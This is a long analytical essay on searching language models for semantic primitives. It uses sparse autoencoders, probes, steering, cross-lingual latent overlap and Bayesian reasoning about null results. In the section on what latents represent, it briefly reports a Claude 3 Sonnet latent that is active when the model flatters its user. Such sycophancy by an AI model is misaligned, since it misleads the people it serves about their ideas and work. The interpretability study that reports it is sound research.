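The random sample shows that most latents are not semantic primes, but it is much too small to show that none are. If a dictionary of 16,384 latents contained all 65 primes, 25 random latents would include none of them about 90% of the time. A researcher would have to examine about 750 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Meta-SAEs also broke the "Einstein" latent into more general pieces, which shows that latents can have parts even if they aren't themselves the parts of word meanings. Grindrod mentions that work but treats it as preliminary.

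Grindrod concludes that latents are meaningful units on the same level as words, and that a holist can simply add them to the network of related meanings. One difficulty is that there is a third direction between any two, which would make the number of units infinite. Grindrod replies that nobody expects a meaningful concept halfway between salt and air conditioning. That is plausible, but the linear representation hypothesis gives a simpler reason, which is that the halfway direction represents a mixture of the two concepts. But this assumes that some directions in the model are basic and others are mixtures, which a strict holist would not accept.

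### Taking COLOUR out of *red*

Fodor's 1998 book *Concepts* gave several reasons for abandoning decomposition. Following W. V. Quine, he doubted that anyone could separate a word's meaning from ordinary facts about the thing without circular reasoning. Linguists had also produced few convincing definitions beyond those of *bachelor* and *vixen*, and there was little evidence that children learn the parts of a concept before the whole.

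Grindrod thinks a defender of decomposition in language models has answers to these objections. Noam Chomsky argued that whether words have such connections in meaning is an empirical question, and features found inside models might help settle it. Definitions may have failed because they only allowed a part to be present or absent, whereas a direction can contribute to an activation to any degree. But graded definitions mean little without a strict limit on the number of parts, because a researcher with 2,304 independent directions and adjustable strengths could "define" any activation in Gemma 2 2B exactly. On learning, Grindrod considers the conflict with the evidence from psychology unresolved.

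Fodor's "residuum problem" is harder. Everything red is coloured, so COLOUR seems to be part of the meaning of *red*. The rest of the meaning must then be whatever distinguishes red from other colours. But nothing could have that quality without being coloured, so the remainder already picks out red things by itself and COLOUR is redundant. Allowing components to come in degrees makes the problem worse. If *king* contains ROYAL, it is unclear what a king with half as much ROYAL would be. Grindrod leaves the problem open.

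It affects some words more than others. Without its last line, the explication of *lie* still describes a possible act, a deliberate falsehood that nobody condemns. ROYAL at half strength could also represent uncertainty about whether someone is royal, which is close to the interpretation of activations in Concept Component Analysis.

Inside a model, what remains of *red* after removing COLOUR is at least well defined. If the COLOUR direction is (1, 0) and *red* is (3, 4), the remainder is (0, 4). A vector can help build a meaning without being a possible meaning itself, much as *-ing* contributes to *growing* without being a word. A researcher could remove COLOUR from the activation at *red* and check whether the model still treats red as a colour and still distinguishes it from blue. If it did both, COLOUR would be as redundant in the model as Fodor thought it was in the definition. If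 it still distinguished red from blue but no longer treated red as a colour, COLOUR and the remainder would have separate functions.

### What a latent can stand for

Even a latent with a reliable label may not represent a concept. Chalmers points out that some latents in Claude 3 Sonnet seem to stand for concepts, such as Rwanda, but another represents something more like a proposition, that a piece of code is unsafe. A third is active when the model flatters its user. This latent may reflect a trait of the model, since a model, like a person, can be sycophantic without having a concept of sycophancy. Other latents might represent attitudes such as uncertainty.

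A latent labelled "wanting" could therefore represent the concept WANT, the proposition that a character wants something, or one of the model's own goals. Only the first could be a primitive. A list of active concepts also isn't enough to identify a proposition. Chalmers notes that if *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

Philosophers mainly judge what an internal state represents by information, meaning what the state correlates with, or by use, meaning what it leads the system to do. Automatic descriptions of latents rely on information, while steering tests rely on use. The two can give different answers. For example, Sakata and colleagues could read a hierarchy in Qwen3 14B but could rarely change it. Chalmers observes that information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy,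 and that use often leaves several interpretations open. Recent theories therefore tend to combine the two.

Many primes are very abstract. A program that reads the passages on which a latent is most active might identify GOOD or BIG, but passages that involve IF, BECAUSE or NOT have no subject matter in common. For these primes, testing how the latent changes the model's output is likely to work better. For example, if a latent represents NOT, adding it while the model processes "Ann is at home" should make the model predict text in which she is somewhere else, and adding it to "Ann is not at home" should not just make the sentence more negative.

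## Do the same units appear across languages and across models?

Most theories of primitives, including NSM, hold that the same basic concepts underlie every language. A latent that is active at *want* but not at French *vouloir* or Turkish *istemek* is therefore a poor candidate for WANT. A latent that appears in only one model is also suspect, because it may reflect that model's training more than the concept. But a shared unit is not necessarily primitive. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet is also active on text about the bridge in several other languages.

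### One plural for many languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for latents shared across languages in two models with 8 billion parameters. Llama 3 8B was trained mostly on English text, while Aya 23 8B was designed for 23 languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Turkish. The experiments used the same 23 languages.

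For each language and each grammatical property, such as number, gender or tense, the researchers summed a sentence's activations at the model's middle layer and trained a linear probe to predict the property from the sum. They then estimated how much each SAE latent influenced the probe's output and listed the 32 most influential. They compared lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of latents on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 32 that share 21 latents contain 43 different latents, so their overlap is 21/43, or 49%.

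The highest overlaps between languages were about 50%, whereas two random lists from a dictionary of this size would usually share nothing. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. When the researchers removed every latent on at least two languages' lists, the probes' average performance in Llama 3 fell to 61%, which the researchers describe as close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these latents lowered it almost as much, to 64%.

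These figures describe what the probes use, and two aspects of the design may inflate them. A sum of activations tends to grow with sentence length, and longer sentences are more likely to contain a plural, so the probes may partly detect length in every language. The SAEs were also trained on mostly English text, so they reconstruct Turkish activations largely from directions that were useful for English. By a standard measure, the SAE's reconstructions preserved 93% of Llama's predictive ability in English, but 85% in Turkish and 81% in Chinese. Information specific to Turkish or Chinese may be in the part that the SAE did not reconstruct.

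A second experiment gives better evidence that the model itself can use the shared latents. Brinkmann and colleagues chose one latent for each property and set it to an extreme value while Llama 3 translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed a translation from present to past tense, or *he* to *she*, and rarely affected the other properties. It worked less well for some properties and sometimes produced nonsense.

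None of these properties is on the list of primes. An NSM analyst would presumably explain the past tense with BEFORE and NOW. Grammatical gender is an even clearer case, because Turkish and many other languages lack it. A latent can therefore be shared by 15 languages without representing anything universal. Some of the shared latents may also combine several properties. The lists of latents for different properties overlapped by 14% on average, but those for "singular" and "masculine" overlapped by 41%. A latent for *he* and its French equivalent *il* could be on both lists without representing number or gender separately.

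### The same sentence in two alphabets

Serbian writers use both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a simple program can convert one into the other without loss. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used this to change a text's appearance without changing a word. The experiment took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and recorded which latents were active at the last token of each. The main model was Gemma 3 27B, with SAEs of 16,384 latents, of which 10 to 20 are typically active at once. The table gives the Jaccard index, averaged over all layers:

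| What differs between the two texts | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Alphabet (Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic) | 0.73 |
| Wording (English sentence and paraphrase) | 0.63 |
| Language (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic) | 0.50 |
| Language, alphabet and wording (English and a Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 |
| All of these and meaning (English and an unrelated Russian sentence) | 0.13 |

The abstract also gives a peak overlap of 0.57, for English and Russian paraphrases at the best layer. The baseline of 0.13 is an average over all layers, so it should be compared with 0.39 rather than 0.57. If each text has 15 active latents, an overlap of 0.39 means that the two texts share about eight, and 0.13 means that they share three or four. So about half of the active latents stay the same when the form of the text changes completely, and more than half of those would not be shared by unrelated sentences.

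Karne selected latents that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose automatic labels described content. Many of these latents are nothing like primitives, with labels such as "Olympic athletes", "political leaders" and "diseases and conditions".

Karne then checked whether these latents were also active on the Serbian versions. At layer 53 of 62, they failed to activate on 7% of English paraphrases, 26% of Serbian sentences in the Latin alphabet and 35% of the same sentences in Cyrillic. Selecting latents that already worked in English and Russian exaggerates the gap between those languages and Serbian. It can't easily explain the gap between the two Serbian alphabets, because Russian also uses Cyrillic, so the selection should, if anything, have favored Serbian Cyrillic. The most likely explanation is that Serbian Cyrillic is rare on the web, and so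 presumably in the training data.

A universal concept may therefore look specific to certain languages only because a model was trained on too little text in the others. If a candidate for WANT is inactive at the Warlpiri word for wanting, the most natural explanation is that the model was trained on very little Warlpiri. Karne also points out that when one latent fails to activate on a sentence, a more general one may be active instead, which the test did not check.

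### Keeping what survives translation

If translating a text changes the latents for spelling and grammar but not those for meaning, researchers could isolate a concept by discarding the latents that change. O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025) tried this on Gemma 2 2B in *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*. They took their concepts from ontologies (formal vocabularies for databases) about academic conferences. They wrote a short and a longer description of each concept, such as "Author", and machine-translated them into French and Chinese. They kept only the latents active for both the English text and the translation, and averaged their values.

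The test was whether similar averages belonged to matching concepts, such as "Author" in two different ontologies. The table shows the correlation between the similarity of two concepts and whether they were a known match:

| Description | English only | English and French | English and Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Longer | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The averages did better in every case, though only slightly for the longer French descriptions. Some of the French result could come from spelling, because words such as *Contribution* are the same in English and French. The Chinese result is harder to explain that way. But the experiment had no control for the effect of discarding latents. Comparing English with an English paraphrase could provide one, because it would also remove unstable latents without involving translation.

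Only three latents survived for the longer description of "Author" in English and Chinese, and their automatic labels have nothing to do with authors. The labels mention the token "Sant", numerical outputs in technical text, and the token "N". O'Reilly and colleagues admit that the labels do not match what a person would expect, but still think the averages are closer to pure meaning. The labels may be wrong, or some latents may survive translation because they are active on nearly every input.

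*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) shows how large this effect can be when matching items such as mathematical statements and database terms by comparing their latents. When all latents counted equally, those active on more than 1% of ordinary text accounted for 56 to 91% of the similarity between items. Giving rarer latents more weight reduced that share to at most 6% and made the matches much more accurate.

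This correction would also hide any prime that is part of the meaning of many words, because its latent should be active on far more than 1% of text. A researcher looking for primes needs to compare them with equally common concepts instead.

### Matching latents between models

Comparing models is harder than comparing languages within one model, because different models' directions are not in the same space. Even two models whose activations have the same number of dimensions can represent the same thing with different directions. Researchers therefore usually compare when latents are active, by running the same text through both models and computing the correlation across tokens between the values of two latents, one from each model. If one latent has the values 0, 3, 0 and 1 on four tokens and the other has 0, 6, 0 and 2, the correlation is 1, even though the second latent's values are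 twice as large.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared Pythia 160M with Mamba 130M, a model that carries earlier text forward in a running summary instead of looking back at individual tokens. For each latent in Pythia, they found the highest correlation with any latent in Mamba, using a million tokens of text. They then repeated the comparison with a second Pythia model and with a second set of SAEs for the first one:

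| Pythia's latents compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs for the same model | 0.81 |
| SAEs for a Pythia model trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
| SAEs for Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture from Pythia to Mamba made little difference to how well SAE latents matched. The average correlation between matched latents was 0.74 across the two architectures and only 0.81 between different SAEs trained on the same model, so most of the disagreement probably comes from the SAEs. More than 30% of Pythia's latents had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95.

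However, the best matches were mostly latents that respond to a single token, such as a particular word, suffix or punctuation mark. Latents for broader themes typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues call single-token latents simple, meaning that they respond to a narrow range of text. A latent for the token *bridge* is simple in this sense, while one for WANT, active at *envious*, *hoped* and *lied*, would be complex. A real primitive might therefore match less well than a latent for one word.

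### How many latents have no match?

The answer depends on what counts as a match. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) also paired each latent with its most highly correlated counterpart, but then dropped pairs that responded most to punctuation or spaces, pairs where the tokens that activated them most strongly had no word in common, and cases where several latents had the same partner. Typically about 20% of pairs remained.

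Some of that 80% of latents may still have counterparts. Latents for commas may match well, and if one model's SAE has split a latent that the other's has kept whole, several latents will share a partner. The samples were also small. The Gemma models were compared on 22,500 tokens, so a latent that is active on one token in a thousand would be active only about 22 times, and its best match may be a coincidence.

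Lan and colleagues were more interested in whether the remaining latents were arranged similarly in both models. They used two scores. SVCCA finds the combinations of dimensions that correlate best between the two spaces and averages those correlations. RSA measures whether latents that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other. For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70 (0.009 for random pairs), while RSA was only 0.195 (almost zero for random pairs). Stretching the space changes RSA but has little effect on SVCCA, so the two models seem to have related arrangements with rather different distances.

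They also calculated SVCCA for groups of latents on particular subjects:

| Subject | Pythia 70M and 160M | Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Nature | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Countries | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| People and roles | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.60 |

In Pythia, time scores lower than countries and emotions. The opposite would be expected if the most basic concepts were the most widely shared, since NSM has eight primes for time and none for any country. Small groups score higher by chance, which explains part of the gap. Shuffled pairs scored 0.05 for the 228 latents about time and 0.15 for the 24 about emotions, a difference too small to explain all of it. In the Gemma models, the result for countries was not statistically significant.

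Lan and colleagues also compared a trained Pythia 70M with a copy whose weights, apart from the embeddings, were random. Only about 1% of pairs survived the filters. This is limited reassurance, because SAEs trained in the same way kept only 2 to 4% of pairs in other comparisons. To find out how much agreement comes from the text alone, they would have to compare two untrained models rather than a trained model and an untrained one.

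At the other extreme, Nagaraj (2026) reports in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* that 99.98% of latents in Mamba 130M are closely aligned with latents in Pythia 70M. That is hard to believe when two sets of SAEs for the same Pythia model have an average best correlation of 0.81. The two studies use different measures, and nearly every latent probably passes Nagaraj's because of how the measure works more than because the models are similar.

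### Training models to share a dictionary

Researchers can train one dictionary for several models instead of matching latents afterwards. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson et al., 2026) did this for Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models with about a billion parameters each. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but latent 500, for example, is meant to represent the same thing in every model. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much of the variance in activations as separate SAEs did. Its latents also correlated 1.8 times as strongly between models as latents from separate SAEs that were matched after training.

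Some of this agreement comes from the training, which rewards each model's latents for reconstructing the other models' activations. Ognev and colleagues reduced this effect by selecting latents separately for each model during testing, and they claim only that a shared dictionary can be learned for these models.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translates the activations of four models into a common space and then trains a single SAE there, with 32 latents active at a time. On the same text, any two models had an overlap of about 0.6, which corresponds to 24 shared latents out of 32. A fifth model, not used to train the SAE, did equally well. The paper describes two of the shared latents. One responds to cardinal numbers, which is at least close to the primes ONE and TWO, and the other responds to words for nationalities, which are clearly not primitive.

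### From shared to primitive

Suppose that a dictionary of 16,384 latents contains one latent for each of the 65 primes. A latent picked at random has a 0.4% chance of being one of them. Suppose also that 90% of the primes and 60% of the other latents appear in a second model. For a latent that appears in both models, the chance of being a prime is

(0.9 × 65) / (0.9 × 65 + 0.6 × 16,319) ≈ 0.6%.

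A latent that appears in only one model has about a 0.1% chance of being a prime. With these invented numbers, failing to find a latent in other models is stronger evidence against it than finding it is evidence for it. Universality is therefore useful for eliminating candidates but poor for confirming them, unless primes are shared much more often than other concepts.

A researcher could test that by putting each prime into the simple sentences that are translatable according to NSM, such as "I want to do this", and measuring how much the active latents overlap between languages. She would do the same for control words that are about as common as the primes in each language. *Go*, *water* and *eat* are good controls because they lack exact equivalents in some languages. If NSM is right, their latents should overlap less than those of the primes.

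If the average overlap were 0.50 for the primes and 0.48 for the controls, we would expect that much sharing from any common words with decent translations. If it were 0.50 and 0.35, the result would support NSM's claim that primes are unusually universal. It still would not show that other concepts contain primes, because a model trained on many languages could learn from its text that some words translate more exactly than others.

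Models might also agree because their training text overlaps. Pythia and Mamba, for example, were both trained on the Pile. To rule this out, researchers could train one model only on English and another only on Japanese, using unrelated documents, and match their latents on translated sentences. Latents for Tokyo might still match because both sets of documents describe the same world, so this experiment would also need the control words.

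Reuse across concepts would distinguish a candidate primitive such as WANT from a concept such as Tokyo better than universality across models does, since many models may have a direction for Tokyo too. A direction for wanting should contribute to the activations for envy and hope in both the English and the Japanese model, but a direction for Tokyo should contribute to very little besides Tokyo.

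## What would a null result establish?

Suppose a researcher searches several models for WANT and the other primes and finds nothing that distinguishes them from ordinary words. The models may have no primitives, her tools may be unable to find them, or NSM may be wrong about human languages. How strongly her result supports each explanation depends on exactly what she failed to find.

### Five ways to find nothing

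| Null result | What it would show about the model if the method works | How the method could be at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Probes cannot read the proposed list | The activations do not contain these concepts in a form the probe can use | Wrong layer, wrong labels or too simple a probe |
| Probes read it no better than a matched list | These concepts have no special status | The control words themselves contain primes |
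| Probes can read it, but steering has no effect | Later layers do not use these directions | The model uses the concept along another direction |
| SAEs do not converge on one inventory | No single set of directions is basic | Training favours composites |
| No small set of directions reconstructs the activations | Meanings are not sums of a few shared parts | The activations also contain much besides meaning |

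Probes will rarely fail on the primes themselves, because an activation usually reveals which word it belongs to. If a probe for WANT couldn't pick out *want*, the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the code. A failure on *envious* and *watched* would be more interesting, but the labels for those words come from explications, and the explication of *envious* may be wrong. To count the failure as evidence against the list of primes, the researcher has to assume that the explications are right and that the model draws the same distinctions as the labels. The second assumption was false for OthelloGPT, whose distinctions differed from those in the first labels researchers tried.

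If the 65 concepts do only as well as matched words, the result is harder to dismiss as a fault in the probe, because most such faults affect both lists equally. A tie would count against the claim that these concepts are special in the model. It would count against primitives in general only if the researcher could also assume that no other list would have done better.

NSM could still be true if steering failed, because it doesn't require any brain or network to compute with WANT. The failure would matter more for a theory like Schank's, if that theory were offered as an account of how people think.

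Researchers already have plenty of evidence that SAEs do not converge on one inventory of primitives. This would show that a model has no such inventory only if SAEs converged when there was one, and feature absorption makes that doubtful.

A null result from reconstruction depends least on the tools, because no list of 65 directions can capture more variance than the first 65 principal components. The researcher must also assume that she has removed everything that isn't word meaning. Even then, the result would rule out only the idea that word meanings are sums of primes, and they could still be made of primes bound to roles.

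None of these results supports a conclusion about human concepts without further argument. NSM is a theory of what words mean in human languages, and its evidence comes from speakers' judgements about paraphrases. If a network used every word correctly but had no trace of primes, that would show that a system can use words without primes, but the explications could still be accurate paraphrases. A null result is evidence against NSM only if networks must encode meaning as people do. There is no strong reason to think they must, since a model learns by predicting the next token in far more text than any child hears, and usually without seeing or touching anything.

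Some theories are more vulnerable to evidence from language models. If a psychologist argues that nobody could learn a distinction from associations alone, a network that learns it from text is a counterexample, even if it works nothing like a brain. GPT-4's success with wings and passengers therefore matters to the claim that the distinction must be inborn.

### How much should a null change our minds?

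It depends on the method's sensitivity, *s*, and on its false-positive rate, *f*, which is how often it reports primitives in models that have none. If π is the probability we gave to primitives beforehand, the probability after a null is

π(1 − *s*) / [π(1 − *s*) + (1 − π)(1 − *f*)].

Take a prior of 50% and a false-positive rate of 30%. With a sensitivity of 80%, the calculation is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.35), or about 22%. With a sensitivity of 40%, it is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.35), or about 46%. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how little a null from a weak method is worth:

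| Sensitivity | Belief after a null | Belief after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 22% | 73% |
| 60% | 36% | 67% |
| 40% | 46% | 57% |
| 30% | 50% | 50% |

Repeating a weak test adds evidence slowly. At a sensitivity of 40%, three independent nulls would lower belief from 50% to about 39%. Three SAEs trained with the same penalty aren't independent, though, because whatever made one miss WANT probably made the others miss it too.

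We can also estimate how much a null result in networks should change our beliefs about people. Suppose there is a 30% chance that networks have primitives if and only if people do, and a 70% chance that the two questions are unrelated. The null result that lowered belief in the model's primitives to 22% would then lower belief in human primitives from 50% to only about 42%. A null result from the weaker method would lower it to 49%.

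### Tests where the answer is known

Nobody has measured how sensitive a search for primes is, but positive controls give some idea. Linear probes recovered OthelloGPT's board state almost perfectly once the labels matched how the network represents it, so probes can be very sensitive to a correctly described feature. SAEs have a harder task because they must find features without a description.

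In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations of 100 numbers each from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 present at a time. They trained four types of SAE, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but a BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3 of the 3,200. Matryoshka SAEs and JumpReLU SAEs (which activate a latent only above a learned threshold) did about as badly as BatchTopK, yet these three types still explained around 67% of the variance.

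The features of real text vary enormously in frequency. When the artificial features did too, the TopK SAE recovered 43% of them and the other SAEs recovered 7 to 9%. They recovered almost only the most common features, so the primes' chances of being recovered are better than the average suggests. If an SAE recovered exactly the most common 8% of features, the rarest of these would be present in about 3% of activations. WANT might be common enough if it really contributes to a large part of the vocabulary, but BELOW and DIE probably wouldn't be.

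This test also packs its features into unusually few dimensions. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.1, compared with 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, so SAEs may be more sensitive on a real model. But they may also be less sensitive there, because concepts in text don't occur independently as the artificial features do.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) made their artificial data more like language. They placed 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with some tending to occur together. They arranged 10,880 of these features in trees, where a feature like "dog" can be present only if "animal" is, and never together with "bird". They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and used each latent as a detector for the feature it matched best. The detectors were scored by F1, which combines false alarms and misses and is 1 for a perfect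 detector. Matryoshka SAEs did best, reaching about 0.88. Probes trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.97.

Every feature in this data is a direction by construction, so a failure of the linear representation hypothesis can't explain the SAEs' errors. The 0.88 figure also overstates recovery, because features that no latent matches don't lower it. Another design, which picks its latents one at a time, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. As the researchers crowded the features more closely, its reconstructions improved and its recovery got worse.

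Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark and got a different ranking. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between true features and their nearest latents was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka, the lowest of the four. The two papers used different measures and settings, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK. Still, a researcher who wants the most sensitive SAE for a real model can't rely on a synthetic test alone to choose it.

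More importantly, none of these controls includes a composite that always contains the same parts in the same proportions, as *envious* might if NSM is right.

### A positive control inside GPT-2

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) found features they could be confident about in a real language model, GPT-2 small. The model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary", which requires tracking the repeated name, the other name, and which came first.

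They averaged the activations over many sentences for each name in each role, and for each order, then subtracted the overall average. The results form a supervised dictionary, in which every entry has a known meaning. Adding three entries to the overall average approximates an activation well. To change Mary to Anna, they subtracted the vector for Mary and added the one for Anna. In over 80% of cases, GPT-2 gave the same answer after such an edit as it did when they replaced the activation with one from a sentence that had the new value.

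Makelov and colleagues then tried to make the same edits with SAEs. With SAEs trained only on sentences of this kind, they could change the order of the names by editing a few latents, and could change the identity of the non-repeated name to a small extent. SAEs trained on general web text often required edits to 32 or more latents, and did about as well as task-trained SAEs whose directions were kept random. The SAEs were not tuned exhaustively, so better ones may exist. But a null result from these SAEs would have been wrong, because the features were in the model.

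One of the failures, which the researchers call occlusion, could also affect a search for primes. In one part of GPT-2, both names affect the answer about equally, but the SAEs learned many latents for the non-repeated name and few for the repeated one, whose vectors were slightly shorter. When the researchers shrank the non-repeated name's vectors, latents for the repeated name began to appear. A direction for WANT could be hidden in the same way by a stronger one that is usually present with it, such as a direction for mental verbs in general.

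### What random directions can score

In most real models nobody knows the true features, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested those scores by limiting what an SAE could learn. In one version, the latents' directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, the directions could change during training but had to keep a minimum cosine similarity with their random starting values.

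The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only one latent. Editing measures whether a researcher can change one fact about a subject such as Paris without changing other facts. The second column follows from geometry, because a latent that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting direction.

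| Minimum similarity to random start | Highest possible similarity to a direction at right angles | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.00 | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 73% | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 69% | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1.00 (fixed) | 0.00 | 43% | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. That seems right for probing, where fixed random directions scored within about 0.05 of ordinary ones, presumably because some of 73,728 latents will correlate with almost any topic by chance. The editing score is more informative than they suggest, since it falls steadily as training is allowed to change the latents less. A similarity of 0.6 is also a very close match in a space with this many dimensions, so the SAEs that did as well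 as ordinary ones at editing were far from random.

Elsewhere the editing score is barely informative. It averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. On layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, ordinary SAEs scored 0.53, while one with fixed random directions that explained none of the variance scored 0.485. If trained and random SAEs tie on such a test, the test is too insensitive to tell them apart.

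Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured how much such scores vary by chance by evaluating the same SAE for Gemma 2 2B five times, changing only the random seed. On the one-latent probing test used above, which covers five datasets, two single evaluations have to differ by more than 0.035 before the difference is reliable. On a newer version with 113 datasets, 0.004 is enough. Two other popular scores, which measure the effects of removing latents, fell during training at some settings, although SAEs should improve with training, so we could learn nothing about primitives from a null result on either.

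### When steering fails

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts came from the automatic labels of published SAE latents, and GPT-4o mini wrote texts about each one. The detection score is roughly the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. For steering, a language model rated whether the output contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The combined steering score runs from 0 to 2, and an output that fails completely on any of the three scores 0.

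| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

The linear probe is one of the best detectors here but the worst at steering. Other directions for the same concepts, learned from the same texts, steered much better. A researcher who steered with the weights of a probe for WANT and saw no effect might conclude that the model doesn't use WANT, when she had only picked a poor direction. She should at least try the difference between averages too.

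The two SAE rows show that choosing latents with labelled texts raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so many of the concepts had a good detector in the dictionary under a different label. That improvement is less impressive because counting words did equally well (last row), so most of the answers could be found from the texts' vocabulary alone.

Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) replied in *Steering LLMs?* that this benchmark had been unfair to SAEs. They relabelled latents for Gemma 2 9B by matching them to tags, such as "baseball", that users give their posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. They filtered the matches for latents likely to affect the output and kept the 50 best for each site. On several sites, steering with these latents roughly matched the benchmark's figure for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but still did worse than prompting. The same approach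 did not work well on Llama 3.1 8B.

The reply shows what the best latents can do, whereas Wu and colleagues measured a broad sample. Better labels probably don't fully explain the difference, because Wu and colleagues also used labelled texts to choose latents, and this didn't improve steering. Prompting scored higher on the new labels too, which suggests that the concepts were easier. Someone looking for primes can't keep only the 50 concepts that work best and must test all 65, including BECAUSE and MAYBE, which are harder to recognise in a text than baseball.

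Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the model rating the outputs made mistakes. Steering with a latent for "cavalry" turned the response to a sentence about a chicken into an answer about a hungry horse, but the rating model scored the concept's presence as 0. Such ratings could easily miss a subtle effect of WANT.

### A null worth having

For the search to be informative, the researcher has to decide in advance on the list of primes, the explications, the layers, the models and the measure of success. Otherwise she can drop PART after it fails, or announce a success because three primes did well in one layer. Testing 65 primes in every layer of four 26-layer models takes 6,760 separate tests, and at the usual 5% threshold about 338 would succeed by chance. So she needs one overall score for the list, and she has to put the control lists of matched words through the same procedure.

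Testing several layers and models reduces the risk of looking in the wrong place. Nonlinear decoders can find concepts that aren't represented as a single direction, such as weekdays in GPT-2, but they need strict controls for memorisation. Researchers should try removing a concept as well as steering with it, and should use more than one estimate of each direction. If the model still behaves normally after a researcher removes WANT, she should check whether a new probe can recover WANT from what is left. She should also run the same interventions on something the model is known to use, such as whether a subject is plural. If those have no effect either, the null result for WANT is uninformative.

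A researcher could measure the sensitivity of the whole procedure by testing it on models trained on languages with planted primitives. She could invent languages in which 20 basic meanings combine, by known rules, into a few thousand words, and train 20 small models on them. She could train 20 more on languages whose word meanings share no parts. Suppose the procedure reports primitives in 16 of the first group and 6 of the second. Its estimated sensitivity would then be 80% and its false-positive rate 30%, as in the calculation above. But with only 20 models, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from about 56% to 94%. Even if the false-positive rate is exactly 30%, belief that primitives exist could be anywhere from 8% to 39% after a null result.

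Planting primitives in a language doesn't guarantee that a model will use them, because it could learn each word separately. A second control would avoid this by adding a known artificial direction to a real model's activations at *envious*, *lied* and other words that should share a part. Gradually weakening the direction would show at what strength the method starts to miss it. This control would test only whether the method can find a shared direction, since the model doesn't use the artificial one.

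The last requirement is a test that can support a claim of no difference. A statistically nonsignificant result isn't enough, because small experiments often miss real differences. In an equivalence test, the researcher first states the smallest difference that would matter, then claims equivalence only if the entire 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin.

Korznikov and colleagues' results show why this matters. In the editing test on Gemma 2 2B, ordinary SAEs averaged 0.720 over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.049. SAEs limited to a similarity of 0.8 averaged 0.728, with a standard deviation of 0.038. The difference is 0.008, and its standard error is

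√(0.049²/3 + 0.038²/3) ≈ 0.036.

With so few runs, the 90% interval is wide, from about −0.07 to +0.09. If a difference of 0.05 matters, we can't conclude from these data that the two kinds of SAE are equivalent. Korznikov and colleagues say that their restricted SAEs "match" ordinary ones, but they ran no equivalence test. In their own significance tests, ordinary SAEs came out ahead in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

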